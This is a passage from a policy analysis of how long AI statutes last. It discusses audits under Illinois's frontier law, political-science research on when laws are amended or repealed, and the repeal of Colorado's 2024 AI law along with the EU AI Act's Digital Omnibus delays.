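Illinois's law is closer to the upper row. It lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds and protects unreleased weights, but the developer decides what to promise on each. The auditor checks whether the developer has kept those promises. The audit is still useful, because a published promise that no outsider checks may be worth little, and the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its framework.

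Audits can also weaken the standards they depend on, because developers will have a reason to write vaguer frameworks when auditors and penalties arrive in 2028. Promising "appropriate evaluations" is much less risky for a company than promising to test every model for help with biological weapons and to delay release if the model passes a stated score, which an auditor can check. Illinois limits this incentive somewhat by requiring developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, so a company that weakens an existing promise has to do it in public.

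The count can also understate a law's effect. SB 813 scores zero, but it could improve the Illinois audits. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and such standards hardly exist yet for frontier AI safety. SB 813 requires California to publish its criteria for auditors by January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins. Illinois doesn't require its auditors to have California's approval, but a developer that wants a credible report might choose an auditor that has it. New York's office could perhaps also require developers to send it the audit reports they prepare for Illinois.

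Some of the obligations can partly substitute for each other. Whistleblowers and auditors can both reveal that a company has ignored its own framework, so a state that has one loses less by lacking the other. The missing items on the list are mostly of a different kind. Incident reports, audits and whistleblowers all produce information, and the three states now have a fair number of ways to get it, but none of their frontier laws lets an official order a developer to act on it. If an Illinois auditor found a dangerous model whose developer had fully followed a lax framework, the auditor would have to report that the developer had complied, and the attorney general could not seek a penalty for breaking the framework.

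## What makes a statute last after it is enacted?

How long a law lasts seems to depend more on who holds power afterward than on how many provisions it contains. Political scientists have measured the effects of elections, party unity and the length of a law's text, but hardly anyone has measured the effect of breadth. The evidence comes from Congress and European lawmaking, and none of it covers frontier AI laws. The oldest of these, California's SB 53, had been in force for only eleven months by December 2026.

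### Which laws get changed

Researchers study how long laws last using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment. For laws, it estimates the chance that legislators will change a law in a given year if they haven't changed it before. Some studies measure the time until a law is first amended, others the time until its funding is cut or it is repealed. Amendments can strengthen a law, so they aren't always a setback for its supporters.

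Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined when Congress amends major federal laws. Laws went without amendment longer if one party controlled Congress and the presidency at enactment, and if the House and Senate were ideologically close. Maltzman and Shipan argue that a united coalition can entrench its policies better than a diverse one. They also found that Congress was more likely to amend long laws and laws that had passed narrowly, according to Nyhan (2009) in *Are bipartisan policies more sustainable?*

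Those results are unfavorable to omnibus bills, which are long and often depend on diverse coalitions. They also bear on Obernolte and Trahan's claim that an AI policy would be "built to last" only if both parties wrote it. Maltzman and Shipan measured support by the share of yes votes in whichever chamber had the closer vote, and a large majority party can produce a high share alone. In a preliminary re-analysis, Shipan instead used the number of minority-party votes against each bill and found no statistically significant effect. A big majority seems to help a law last, but it's less clear that the votes have to come from both parties.

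Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell's *After Enactment* (2010) followed federal domestic programs created since 1971 and recorded when Congress ended them or changed their funding. Programs were more likely to be ended or cut when the party balance in Congress shifted from what it was when they were created. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik cites Berry, Burden and Howell's estimate that a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programs would end or change form within ten years. The study can't show whether long statutes are less durable, because it tracks programs, and one statute can create many.

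Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied major repeals from 1877 to 2012 (LegBranch, *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, 2015). Repeal became more likely as voters removed the coalition that had passed a law, and less likely the further apart the House and Senate were. Repeals clustered when a united majority had taken power after a long time in the minority, as Republicans did in 1995. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa reports that unified government alone only weakly predicted repeal, and that the chance of repeal dropped sharply after a law's first ten years. He and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly.

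The effect of divided government at enactment is less settled. Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, note that in American research, the durability advantage of laws passed under unified government fades after a few years and then reverses. In their own sample of more than 2,500 laws enacted in France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom from 2006 to 2012, stronger majorities made less durable laws, though mainly in Italy and the UK. Findings on later changes in control are more consistent. Borghetto and Mäder (2014), in *EU law revisions and legislative drift*, studied 158 major EU acts and found that major revisions were more likely once decision-makers' preferences had shifted.

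Brenner and Fazekas also found that each additional 1,000 words raised a law's risk of being amended for the first time by 0.8 percent. If that rate holds for longer texts, a law with 10,000 more words than another faces about 8 percent more risk, and one with 50,000 more words faces about 49 percent more. Most state frontier bills are short enough that this effect would hardly matter. Laws whose likely effects were formally assessed before passage faced 32 to 42 percent less risk. But governments choose which laws to assess, so the assessments may not have caused the difference.

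A law's length is a poor measure of its breadth. Tsebelis (2025), in *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length*, finds that countries amend long constitutions more often than the difficulty of amending them would predict. He connects this to detail, meaning the number of words per subject. If the same holds for statutes, a law that specifies one duty in great detail could be more fragile than a law that states ten duties in general terms. Shaffer (2021) also finds that important laws tend to be more complex when they pass under divided government, so comparing long and short laws partly means comparing the governments that wrote them.

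### Why weak laws are hard to repeal too

Repealing a law takes the same approvals as passing one, so the veto players who make a safety law hard to enact also make it hard to remove, whether the law is good or bad.

Cameron and McCarty's bargaining example shows how a law can last even when the legislature and the executive both want to change it. On their scale, 0 can stand for no regulation, the legislature's ideal is 1 and a reluctant executive's ideal is 0.25. Suppose a more willing predecessor signed a law at 0.9. The executive would like to weaken it, but the legislature would refuse. If the law were at 0.3 instead, the legislature would like to strengthen it, but the executive would refuse. Any law between 0.25 and 1 stays in place, because changing it would leave one of the two worse off.

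Suppose an election brings in a legislature whose ideal is 0.1. The legislature and the executive both want weaker rules than either law contains, and the executive will sign any change that leaves the law no farther from 0.25 than it is now.

| Law in force | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Mild law (0.3) | Stays at 0.3 | Falls to 0.2 |
| Strict law (0.9) | Stays at 0.9 | Falls to 0.1 |

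The executive won't let the mild law fall from 0.3 to below 0.2, because those two points are equally far from its preferred 0.25. But if the strict law is in force, the new legislature can get the 0.1 it wants, because the executive prefers 0.1 to 0.9. The strict law therefore ends up weaker than the mild one. The example leaves out the difficulty of passing a bill and any groups that would defend the law, so it shows that this can happen to strict laws, not that it usually does.

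Repealing a law seems to be harder than enacting one. Ragusa and Birkhead sorted 60 years of congressional bills into five types, and repeals were the least likely to pass. Ragusa argues that the sponsor of a new law can add concessions until enough members agree (logrolling), whereas a pure repeal offers only a choice between the current policy and the old one. Ragusa also argues that by the time a repeal is proposed, groups that benefit from the law have organized to keep it, and the party that passed it will defend it as part of its reputation.

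The difficulty of repealing laws can encourage extreme ones. Stephenson (2013), in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?*, argues that a party with temporary control of every veto point has less reason to compromise if its rivals will find its laws hard to repeal. Such a party might pass a strict AI law with little outside support, and that law would be vulnerable to repeal if the party's opponents gained the same control.

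A party that controls Congress and the presidency still usually lacks the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. In 2017 Republicans used budget reconciliation, which avoids that requirement, to cut the penalty for not having health insurance to zero. A duty to audit AI models would be harder to remove that way because it has little effect on the federal budget. But as Ragusa points out, Congress can also effectively undo a law by withholding money, and a safety regulator can't do much without money for staff.

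Divided power gives state frontier AI laws less protection. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their laws, so one party could also repeal them. The laws are safe from state repeal as long as that party wants them, but Congress can displace them without the states' consent.

### Reforms that create their own defenders

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines what happens to reforms that benefit the general public but hurt well-organized groups. Frontier safety laws fit that description because nearly everyone would benefit a little from a lower risk of catastrophe, while a few companies bear most of the cost. After a reform passes, the public loses interest but the losing groups stay organized. Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the old alliances and lead companies to make investments that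 depend on the new rules.

Airline deregulation is one of his cases. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, decided which airlines could fly between which cities and what they could charge. It admitted no new major carrier for four decades. When Congress took up deregulation in the 1970s, most large airlines still liked the arrangement, with United the main exception. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978 anyway. The act phased out control of routes and then fares, and closed the board at the end of 1984. It also subsidized flights to small towns that feared losing service.

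The airlines then rebuilt their businesses around hub airports, frequent-flyer programs and computer systems that adjusted prices to demand. New low-fare carriers such as People Express entered the market, and some older airlines, including Braniff, went bankrupt. Passengers complained about crowding and delays, and several airlines lost heavily. But the surviving companies had no common interest in returning to regulation. Their networks would have made little sense under the old rules, the newcomers would have lost their routes, and the agency that once ran the system no longer existed. Congress never restored general control of fares.

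The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top income tax rate from 50 to 28 percent and closed many tax breaks to pay for the cut, but later changes eroded both reforms. Congress raised the top rate in 1990 and 1993, and new tax breaks accumulated. Few taxpayers had reorganized their affairs in ways that gave them a reason to defend the simpler code, and the committees that wrote tax breaks before 1986 remained in place.

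A duty to audit AI models is more likely to create defenders than a duty to publish a document. Illinois's law will give auditing firms yearly income starting in 2028, and California's approval scheme may give some of them a credential worth protecting. Those firms might defend the audit requirement without caring whether the audits are strict, because they get paid either way. The Illinois clause is most vulnerable before 2028, because few firms will depend on it until then.

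Companies' expectations can reinforce this process. According to a summary in Grantome, a database of research grants, of Maltzman and Shipan's wider project, companies have little reason to invest in complying with a law they expect legislators to revise or rescind. A law that looks temporary therefore attracts less of the investment that would help it last. Patashnik's evidence comes from case studies, which can show how a reform becomes entrenched but not how often.

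### Laws that fade without a vote

A law can also stay on the books but stop working. Jacob Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) calls this policy drift. In Hacker's account, American social programs kept most of their formal rules while jobs and families changed, so they protected people against fewer of the risks they faced. Opponents could weaken the programs without repealing them, just by blocking updates.

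The federal minimum wage, for example, stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025 while inflation reduced its value by about a third. A president or a filibustering Senate minority could block an increase, even though neither could have passed a cut.

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois all use a fixed threshold of 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is exposed to drift because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, for example, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 6 × 10^24 in four years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without triggering the law, even though its text had not changed. The threshold also counts only training computation, so it misses improvements that come from letting a finished model work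 longer on a problem.

Cheaper computing also makes a threshold of 10^26 operations too broad, because more companies can reach it with models that have become ordinary. The laws' revenue tests limit that problem, but they exempt a small company with a dangerous model from most of the duties.

Veto players make drift hard to correct. Suppose a law starts with an effective strictness of 0.6 on Cameron and McCarty's scale and slips to 0.4 as technology changes. An executive whose ideal is 0.25 prefers the weakened law and will veto any update that would restore its strictness. The same veto players who protect a law from repeal can therefore block the amendments needed to keep it effective.

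A regulator with the power to change the threshold could update it without a new vote, but none of the three states has clearly given a regulator that power. A hostile administration could use the same power just as easily to raise the threshold. Hacker documented drift in social policy, so applying the concept to computing thresholds is an argument by analogy, though the mechanism seems very similar.

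### Does breadth protect a law?

The argument for a broad law is that its many parts attract many defenders. Auditors would defend the audits, unions the whistleblower rules, and universities the public computing cluster. The parts may also depend on one another, which would make it harder to repeal just one. In Illinois, for example, repealing the safety framework requirement would leave it unclear what auditors should check.

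But an omnibus bill forces a joint vote on its provisions only at enactment. Opponents can later attack the provisions one at a time, and each may have few defenders. In the lobbying model used earlier, a group that would fight one bill repealing two safety duties may ignore two bills that each repeal one, unless it expects the second.

Scheffler (2024) describes several of the most consequential provisions of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, a very broad health law, as "ghosts" because Congress or the courts repealed or weakened them while the law itself survived. Some never took effect, including a tax on expensive employer health plans that was meant to restrain medical costs. Congress delayed the tax for years and repealed it in 2019. Scheffler traces these losses partly to trade-offs between getting a law enacted and entrenching it. A delayed start date is a plausible example, since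 it softens opposition at enactment but gives opponents years to act before anyone benefits.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 had a similar fate. Ragusa expected it to escape full repeal, partly because many of its clean-energy subsidies went to Republican districts. It did, but in 2025 Congress ended or shortened many of the energy tax credits while leaving most of the law's Medicare drug price negotiation program in place. Breadth seems to have protected both laws from full repeal better than it protected their individual provisions, and for frontier safety the survival of individual provisions matters more.

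An unpopular part of a law can also bring down the popular parts. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 limited what older Americans paid for hospital stays and doctors, and added prescription drug coverage. It passed with large majorities from both parties. To pay for the benefits, Congress charged those with higher incomes an extra premium of up to $800 a year, although many of them already had similar coverage from former employers. They protested furiously, and Congress repealed most of the law in 1989. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* points out that the case does not fit all of Ragusa's conditions for a successful repeal.

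Congress kept several of the 1988 act's provisions for poorer patients, which suggests that legislators can sometimes save the popular parts of a broad law. In a frontier safety law, the closest equivalent to the extra premium would probably be liability, which imposes large costs on companies able to campaign against it. Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, which the state has already repealed, is a more direct test.

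Nobody has measured whether a broad law gains more defenders than opponents. The closest evidence is *The roots of legislative durability*, a dissertation that traces all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. Durable laws tended to exclude provisions unrelated to their main subject. The longest-lasting provisions had usually gone through lengthy deliberation, and Congress had not voted on them in the last moments of a session.

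This is a problem for the best strategy for getting a narrow safety rule enacted, which is to attach it to a budget or defense bill. The rule would be unrelated to most of the bill, and Congress often passes these packages in a hurry. The dissertation's findings are less discouraging for a broad bill devoted to frontier safety, because its parts all concern one subject. The dissertation also found that durable provisions had normally gone through several committees in each chamber, which is more likely for a broad bill. These are correlations, however, and committees may take more care over laws that legislators already expect to matter for a long time.

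### Severability and sunset clauses

A severability clause states that if a court strikes down one part of a law, the rest should stay in force. The clause matters more as a law gets broader. Suppose a law has ten obligations, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being unconstitutional. If one invalid obligation voids the whole law, the law has about a 40 percent chance of being struck down, and the expected loss is about four obligations. If courts can strike down each obligation separately, the expected loss is half an obligation, the same as for ten single-obligation laws.

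The Affordable Care Act had no severability clause. After Congress cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero, a federal judge in Texas ruled in 2018 that the requirement to have insurance was no longer constitutional and that the entire law was therefore invalid. The dispute over this one provision threatened hundreds of others for more than two years, until the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2021 because the challengers had no legal right to sue.

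Severability can also undo a bargain. If a federal law trades safety duties for preemption, a court might strike down the duties and leave the preemption clause in place. States could then no longer regulate, and no federal rules would replace theirs. Under the payoffs used earlier for that trade, Senate Democrats would go from a gain of 1 to a loss of 3. Legislators making such a deal may instead want a clause that ends preemption if a court strikes down the duties.

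Maltzman and Shipan tested whether severability clauses affect how soon courts take up a law. Courts took up laws sooner if the laws were divisive and complex and had passed under divided government, but a severability clause made no difference. That result doesn't show how much of a law survives once a court hears the case.

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This reverses the effect of veto players, since any one of them can end the law by refusing to act. In Cameron and McCarty's original example, if the law expires and policy goes back to 0, the executive will accept a renewal at up to 0.5. A strict law at 0.9 would therefore come back at 0.5. A weak law at 0.25 could also come back at 0.5, although without the sunset the executive would have blocked any attempt to strengthen it. Sunsets are therefore bad for strict laws but useful to sponsors who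 had to start with a weak one.

An expiry date also forces legislators to revisit an outdated threshold, which makes it a possible remedy for policy drift. In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) is skeptical of temporary laws in general, arguing that they lack the benefits their supporters claim and harm the political process. Temporary laws may also discourage the investments that Patashnik thinks make reforms last, because an auditing firm has less reason to hire specialists for a duty that might end in three years. Both objections are arguments rather than measurements of how expiry dates affect safety rules.

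A broad law faces a different risk at renewal than several narrow ones. Suppose each renewal bill independently has a 90 percent chance of passing. If ten obligations were split among ten laws with separate renewal dates, nine would survive on average, but all ten would survive only about 35 percent of the time. If an omnibus with a single date contained all ten, nine would still survive on average, but with a 90 percent chance of keeping everything and a 10 percent chance of losing everything. The omnibus might have better odds if its renewal became part of a must-pass bill, but it could also have worse odds, because a single disliked provision can delay the whole renewal.

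## What has happened to broad AI statutes that did pass?

Lawmakers weakened or delayed two of the broadest AI laws of 2024 before their largest parts took effect. Colorado repealed its law in May 2026 and replaced it with a milder one. Two months later the European Union delayed most of the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI by 12 to 16 months but left the rules for the most capable models almost unchanged. Both sets of rules are in the same statute, so its breadth alone can't explain why only one was delayed.

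### Colorado's law of 2024

Colorado's SB 24-205 dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It contained nothing on biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so its history is evidence about broad AI laws in general and bears on frontier safety laws only by analogy.

The law required both developers, who make such systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the tasks, such as yearly reviews and impact assessments, that a company would have had to complete to be presumed to have taken such care. The bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate, on the final vote, 28 to 7. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 17, 2024, despite reservations. In a letter to legislators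 quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, he noted that few states had tried to regulate the industry "on such a scale".

Companies were supposed to comply with Colorado's 2024 AI law from February 1, 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators moved the date to June 30, 2026, according to an update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that they introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, 2026, and that Governor Polis signed it on May 14. Some articles from June 2026 still give June 30 as the start date, but SB 26-189 had already repealed the 2024 law, whose duties on companies never took effect.

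### What the replacement kept

The table compares the official summary of the 2024 law with the signed text of the new one, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | None; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Developer informs deployers about the system | Yes, including material for impact assessments | Yes: uses, training data, known limits and major updates |
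| Developer's public statement on managing risks | Yes | None |
| Developer reports discrimination risks to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Deployer's risk management program | Yes | None |
| Deployer's impact assessment | Yes | None |
| Deployer's yearly review for discrimination | Yes | None |
| Deployer's public statement on managing risks | Yes | None |
| Deployer reports discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
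| Notice to the person affected | Yes | Yes, with a plain-language account within 30 days if the decision goes against them |
| Chance to correct wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of a bad outcome | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Yes | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

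The replacement keeps four of the 12 specific duties: informing deployers, notifying the people affected, letting them correct their data and offering human review. It drops the duties that would have made companies look for discrimination and report what they found. California's legislature made a similar choice in moving from SB 1047 to SB 53.

Colorado's legislators cut the law's duties much more than the range of subjects it covers. The new law still applies to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. In some respects it reaches further than the old one. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), it covers a wider class of software, and a company can't necessarily avoid it by having a person make the final decision. But Holland & Knight (2026) list new accommodations for health care providers,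 insurers, lenders, schools and makers of medical devices.

The law does add one rule with some force, which voids any contract clause that makes a developer or a deployer pay for the other's discrimination. A software vendor therefore can't easily push all of its legal risk onto its customers. But the legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would need less than half of one employee's time.

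### Who wanted the change

Businesses had criticized the 2024 law from the start, and Polis shared some of their doubts. PYMNTS also attributes the new bill to a state working group's earlier recommendations and a constitutional challenge in court.

The original sponsors of Colorado's 2024 law eventually supported replacing it. Senator Robert Rodriguez led both bills, and Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, his House partners in 2024, also sponsored the replacement. Several Republicans did too, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support.

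Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in Colorado throughout, whereas in Congress repeal tends to follow a change of power. The sponsors also avoided the weakness Ragusa sees in pure repeals by offering the old law's supporters concessions in the replacement, such as the right to human review.

The long wait before the start date probably made the retreat easier. It gave opponents a regular and a special session in 2025, and another regular session in 2026, to change the law before any consumer had used it. No company yet had a business in impact assessments to lose.

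### The xAI lawsuit and the state of enforcement

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court on April 9, 2026, to stop the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Attorney General Phil Weiser said that he would not enforce the law that summer while the replacement was pending, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports. On April 27 the court issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

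Rodriguez and his colleagues introduced the replacement four days later. By then, nobody was going to enforce the stricter law in the near future, so a legislator who voted against the milder bill could no longer count on getting the stricter one. In terms of veto-player theory, the status quo had become much worse for supporters of regulation. This can't fully explain the replacement, because legislators had been trying to revise the law since 2024.

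The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the attorney general had published draft rules in August and scheduled a hearing on them for October 26, while the suit was still pending and enforcement was suspended. Colorado has had a broad AI statute on its books for two and a half years without enforcing a duty under it.

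The political dispute continued after Colorado repealed its ban on "algorithmic discrimination". Two months later, in July, the Trump administration issued a proposal against state AI laws that singled out the repealed ban (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### How rules for models entered a product-safety law

The European Commission modeled its 2021 proposal for the AI Act on EU product-safety law. Under that law, a company that makes an elevator or a medical device must assess the product's risks, document its design and show that it meets EU requirements before selling it. The proposal applied the same method to AI systems with certain "high-risk" purposes, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so a company that trained one would have had few duties.

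In December 2022, the week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council of member governments added a clause on general-purpose AI but left most of the details to the Commission. In June 2023, the European Parliament went further and proposed direct duties for the developers of such models. By October, negotiators were moving toward a two-tier system with extra duties for the most powerful models.

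France, Germany and Italy objected in November. They argued in a joint paper that the EU should regulate the uses of AI and leave the models to "mandatory self-regulation", through codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. Two startups that trained their own models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against binding rules. The dispute put the whole Act in doubt, because the Parliament would not accept a law that exempted the models behind ChatGPT.

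The three countries needed only one more to be able to block the law in the Council. Blocking a law takes at least four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population, and these three had about 47 percent. The other governments would also have been reluctant to outvote the EU's three largest members.

After three days of talks, the negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023 that kept binding rules for models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the stricter tier, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers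 can show that they comply by following a code of practice that companies help to write, which gave the three governments some of the self-regulation they had asked for.

### Did the wider package carry the model rules?

Hypothetical payoffs show how the package could have helped. Suppose the three governments valued the rest of the Act at +3 and binding rules for models at −2. They would oppose a separate law on models but accept both together, for a gain of 1. They would still prefer the Act without the model rules, so the package helps only if the Parliament refuses to pass the Act without them.

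The final talks fit this account. The same negotiators also had to settle how far police could use facial recognition in public places. The Parliament wanted a ban and the governments wanted exceptions, which the deal included. The European elections of June 2024 gave both sides a deadline, since a delay would have left the Act to a new Parliament with different priorities. A separate law on models would have had no such deadline and would have needed a new proposal from the Commission.

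Bundling probably helped the model rules pass, but no one can say how a separate bill would have done. The rules became milder during the talks, and the three governments might have accepted the final version on its own. Bundling also put the rest of the Act at risk, which nearly failed over a subject that was not in the original proposal.

The Act is fairly complete when measured against the ten safety obligations used to assess American laws. It makes about six of them binding: testing, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, security of model weights, a regulator that can update the rules, and a power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It does not require independent audits, a shutdown capability or new liability for harm, and the duty to write a safety framework comes from the voluntary code. California, New York and Illinois together have five of the ten.

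### What the Digital Omnibus delayed and cut

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on November 19, 2025. The proposal would give companies that use AI to analyze CVs, grade exams or assess loan applications more time to comply, Euronews (2025) reported. The Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and the Council approved it on June 29. The law took effect on July 27, six days before most of the rules for high-risk AI would have started.

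The text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes these main changes:

- **High-risk uses**, such as hiring and lending, now come under the rules on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026.
- **High-risk AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices, comes under them on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.
- **Machinery** leaves the Act's direct reach, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into a separate law on machines.
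- **Training staff to understand AI** becomes a weaker duty. Companies must take measures to support such training, but they no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge.
- **AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent**, or images of child sexual abuse, is now illegal to sell or use for that purpose. This ban took effect on December 2, 2026.

The last item is an addition, which shows that reopening a broad law can also strengthen it. Legislators added the ban in response to a scandal over such images from xAI's chatbot Grok. Companies needed the delay before August 2, so the Omnibus was close to must-pass legislation, and the ban gave members who disliked the delay a reason to vote for the Omnibus.

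According to the regulation, the delay was necessary because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up authorities to enforce the rules. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), places the regulation in a "simplification" program of ten packages that also cover farming, chemicals, defense and the environment. European leaders wanted to reduce paperwork for businesses generally, so the high-risk rules might have come under pressure even if the AI Act had been much shorter.

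The Omnibus left the duties on the most capable models almost unchanged. The law firm Steptoe notes that it does not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. It changes one related provision, removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice formal legal approval. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, and developers can still rely on a code it finds adequate. The Commission also keeps its power to update the computing threshold without a new law.

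Some large developers will face more supervision. The Omnibus puts the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect the company's premises, order it to explain its systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover.

### Breadth, cost or lead time?

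All the rules in the next table come from the same statute, so the Act's breadth can't explain why the Omnibus treated them differently. The lead time runs from August 1, 2024, when the Act entered into force.

| Part of the AI Act | Who mainly bears the cost | Lead time | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Few companies | 6 months | Kept and extended |
| Staff training in AI | Every company that provides or uses AI systems | 6 months | Weakened |
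| General-purpose models | Few developers, and fewer still in the strict tier | 12 months | Kept, with one small change |
| Labeling AI-generated content | Providers and users of generative AI | 24 months | Kept; four more months to mark output from existing systems |
| High-risk uses | Employers, banks, schools and their suppliers | 24 months | Delayed 16 months |
| High-risk products | Manufacturers | 36 months | Delayed 12 months; machinery moved out |

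Long lead times may explain part of the pattern, since the EU delayed the rules that had the longest to wait before taking effect. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the model rules and the high-risk rules. The model rules were due to start within a month, and the EU could hardly have passed a law to stop them in time. The high-risk rules were still 13 months away. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication, so a duty that starts soon after enactment is hard to delay.

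But lead time doesn't explain why the EU weakened the training duty, which had already been in force for nearly 18 months. Nor does it explain the labeling rules, which had as long a lead time as the rules for high-risk uses but mostly started on schedule. Legislators also tend to give companies more time to prepare for expensive duties, so a long lead time may partly reflect high cost.

A better explanation is the cost to many ordinary businesses. The EU weakened or delayed the rules that reached employers, banks and manufacturers, but not those aimed at a few companies. Colorado's law also applied to ordinary businesses that had never trained a model. The labeling rules fit this explanation less well because many companies must follow them, but marking an image as AI-generated costs much less than documenting and testing a hiring system.

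This differs somewhat from what Patashnik's work on reform would suggest, since frontier developers are a small, organized group. But employers and manufacturers are organized too, and every legislator's district has some of them. Most of the large model developers had also signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that has already promised to test its models gains less from the repeal of a duty to do so.

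The two halves of the AI Act also differed in how much outside preparation they needed. The high-risk rules depended on technical standards for many industries and on authorities in 27 countries. The model rules needed one code, which the EU published in July 2025, and one regulator, the Commission. Breadth matters indirectly, because a law that covers more industries needs more standards, and any of them can be late. Colorado's law didn't depend on standards in this way and failed anyway, so the need for preparation can't explain both retreats.

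The most plausible explanation is that legislators retreated because the laws imposed costs on many businesses, and that long lead times gave them the chance to do so. Breadth probably mattered mainly because it increased the number of businesses that had to pay. If so, a frontier law with ten duties for five companies is less vulnerable to a similar retreat than Colorado's law was. But that inference rests on two laws and a single reopening of the AI Act, and a government that wants to help its own model developers, as France did in 2023, could still target the Act's frontier chapter if it is reopened again.

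### Broad and narrow laws so far

The table shows each law's record up to early December 2026. The AI Act's signing date comes from EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and the Connecticut dates come from Mills.

| Law | Type | Enacted | In force | Delay, cut or repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Broad | May 17, 2024 | Duties never took effect | Delayed in 2025, repealed in May 2026 |
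| EU AI Act | Broad | June 13, 2024 | In stages from February 2025 | High-risk rules delayed and some duties cut in July 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Broad in subjects, with few duties | May 14, 2026 | Due January 1, 2027 | None, but xAI's suit could delay it |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Broad | June 2, 2026 | In stages from October 1, 2026 | None |
| California SB 53 | Narrow | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | None |
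| New York RAISE Act | Narrow | December 19, 2025 | Due January 1, 2027 | Cut in March 2026, as agreed at signing |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Narrow | Spring 2026 | August 1, 2026 | None, but xAI has appealed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Narrow | July 6, 2026 | Due January 1, 2027; audits in 2028 | None |
| California SB 813 | Narrow | September 9, 2026 | State must set auditor criteria by January 1, 2028 | None |

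Minnesota's law bans AI tools that create realistic nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued to block it too, but a federal judge let the state enforce the law while the case continues, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the ruling mainly to the company's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. In Colorado, xAI had sued almost three months before the law was due to start. The judge's two reasons in Minnesota had nothing to do with how many subjects the law covered, so the ruling does not show that narrow laws do better in court.

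The narrow laws in the table appear more durable than the broad ones, but they are also newer. Both laws from 2024 were broad, and each was delayed or repealed. Of the seven laws enacted since, only RAISE, a narrow law, has lost any of its content. Age therefore explains the pattern about as well as breadth does.

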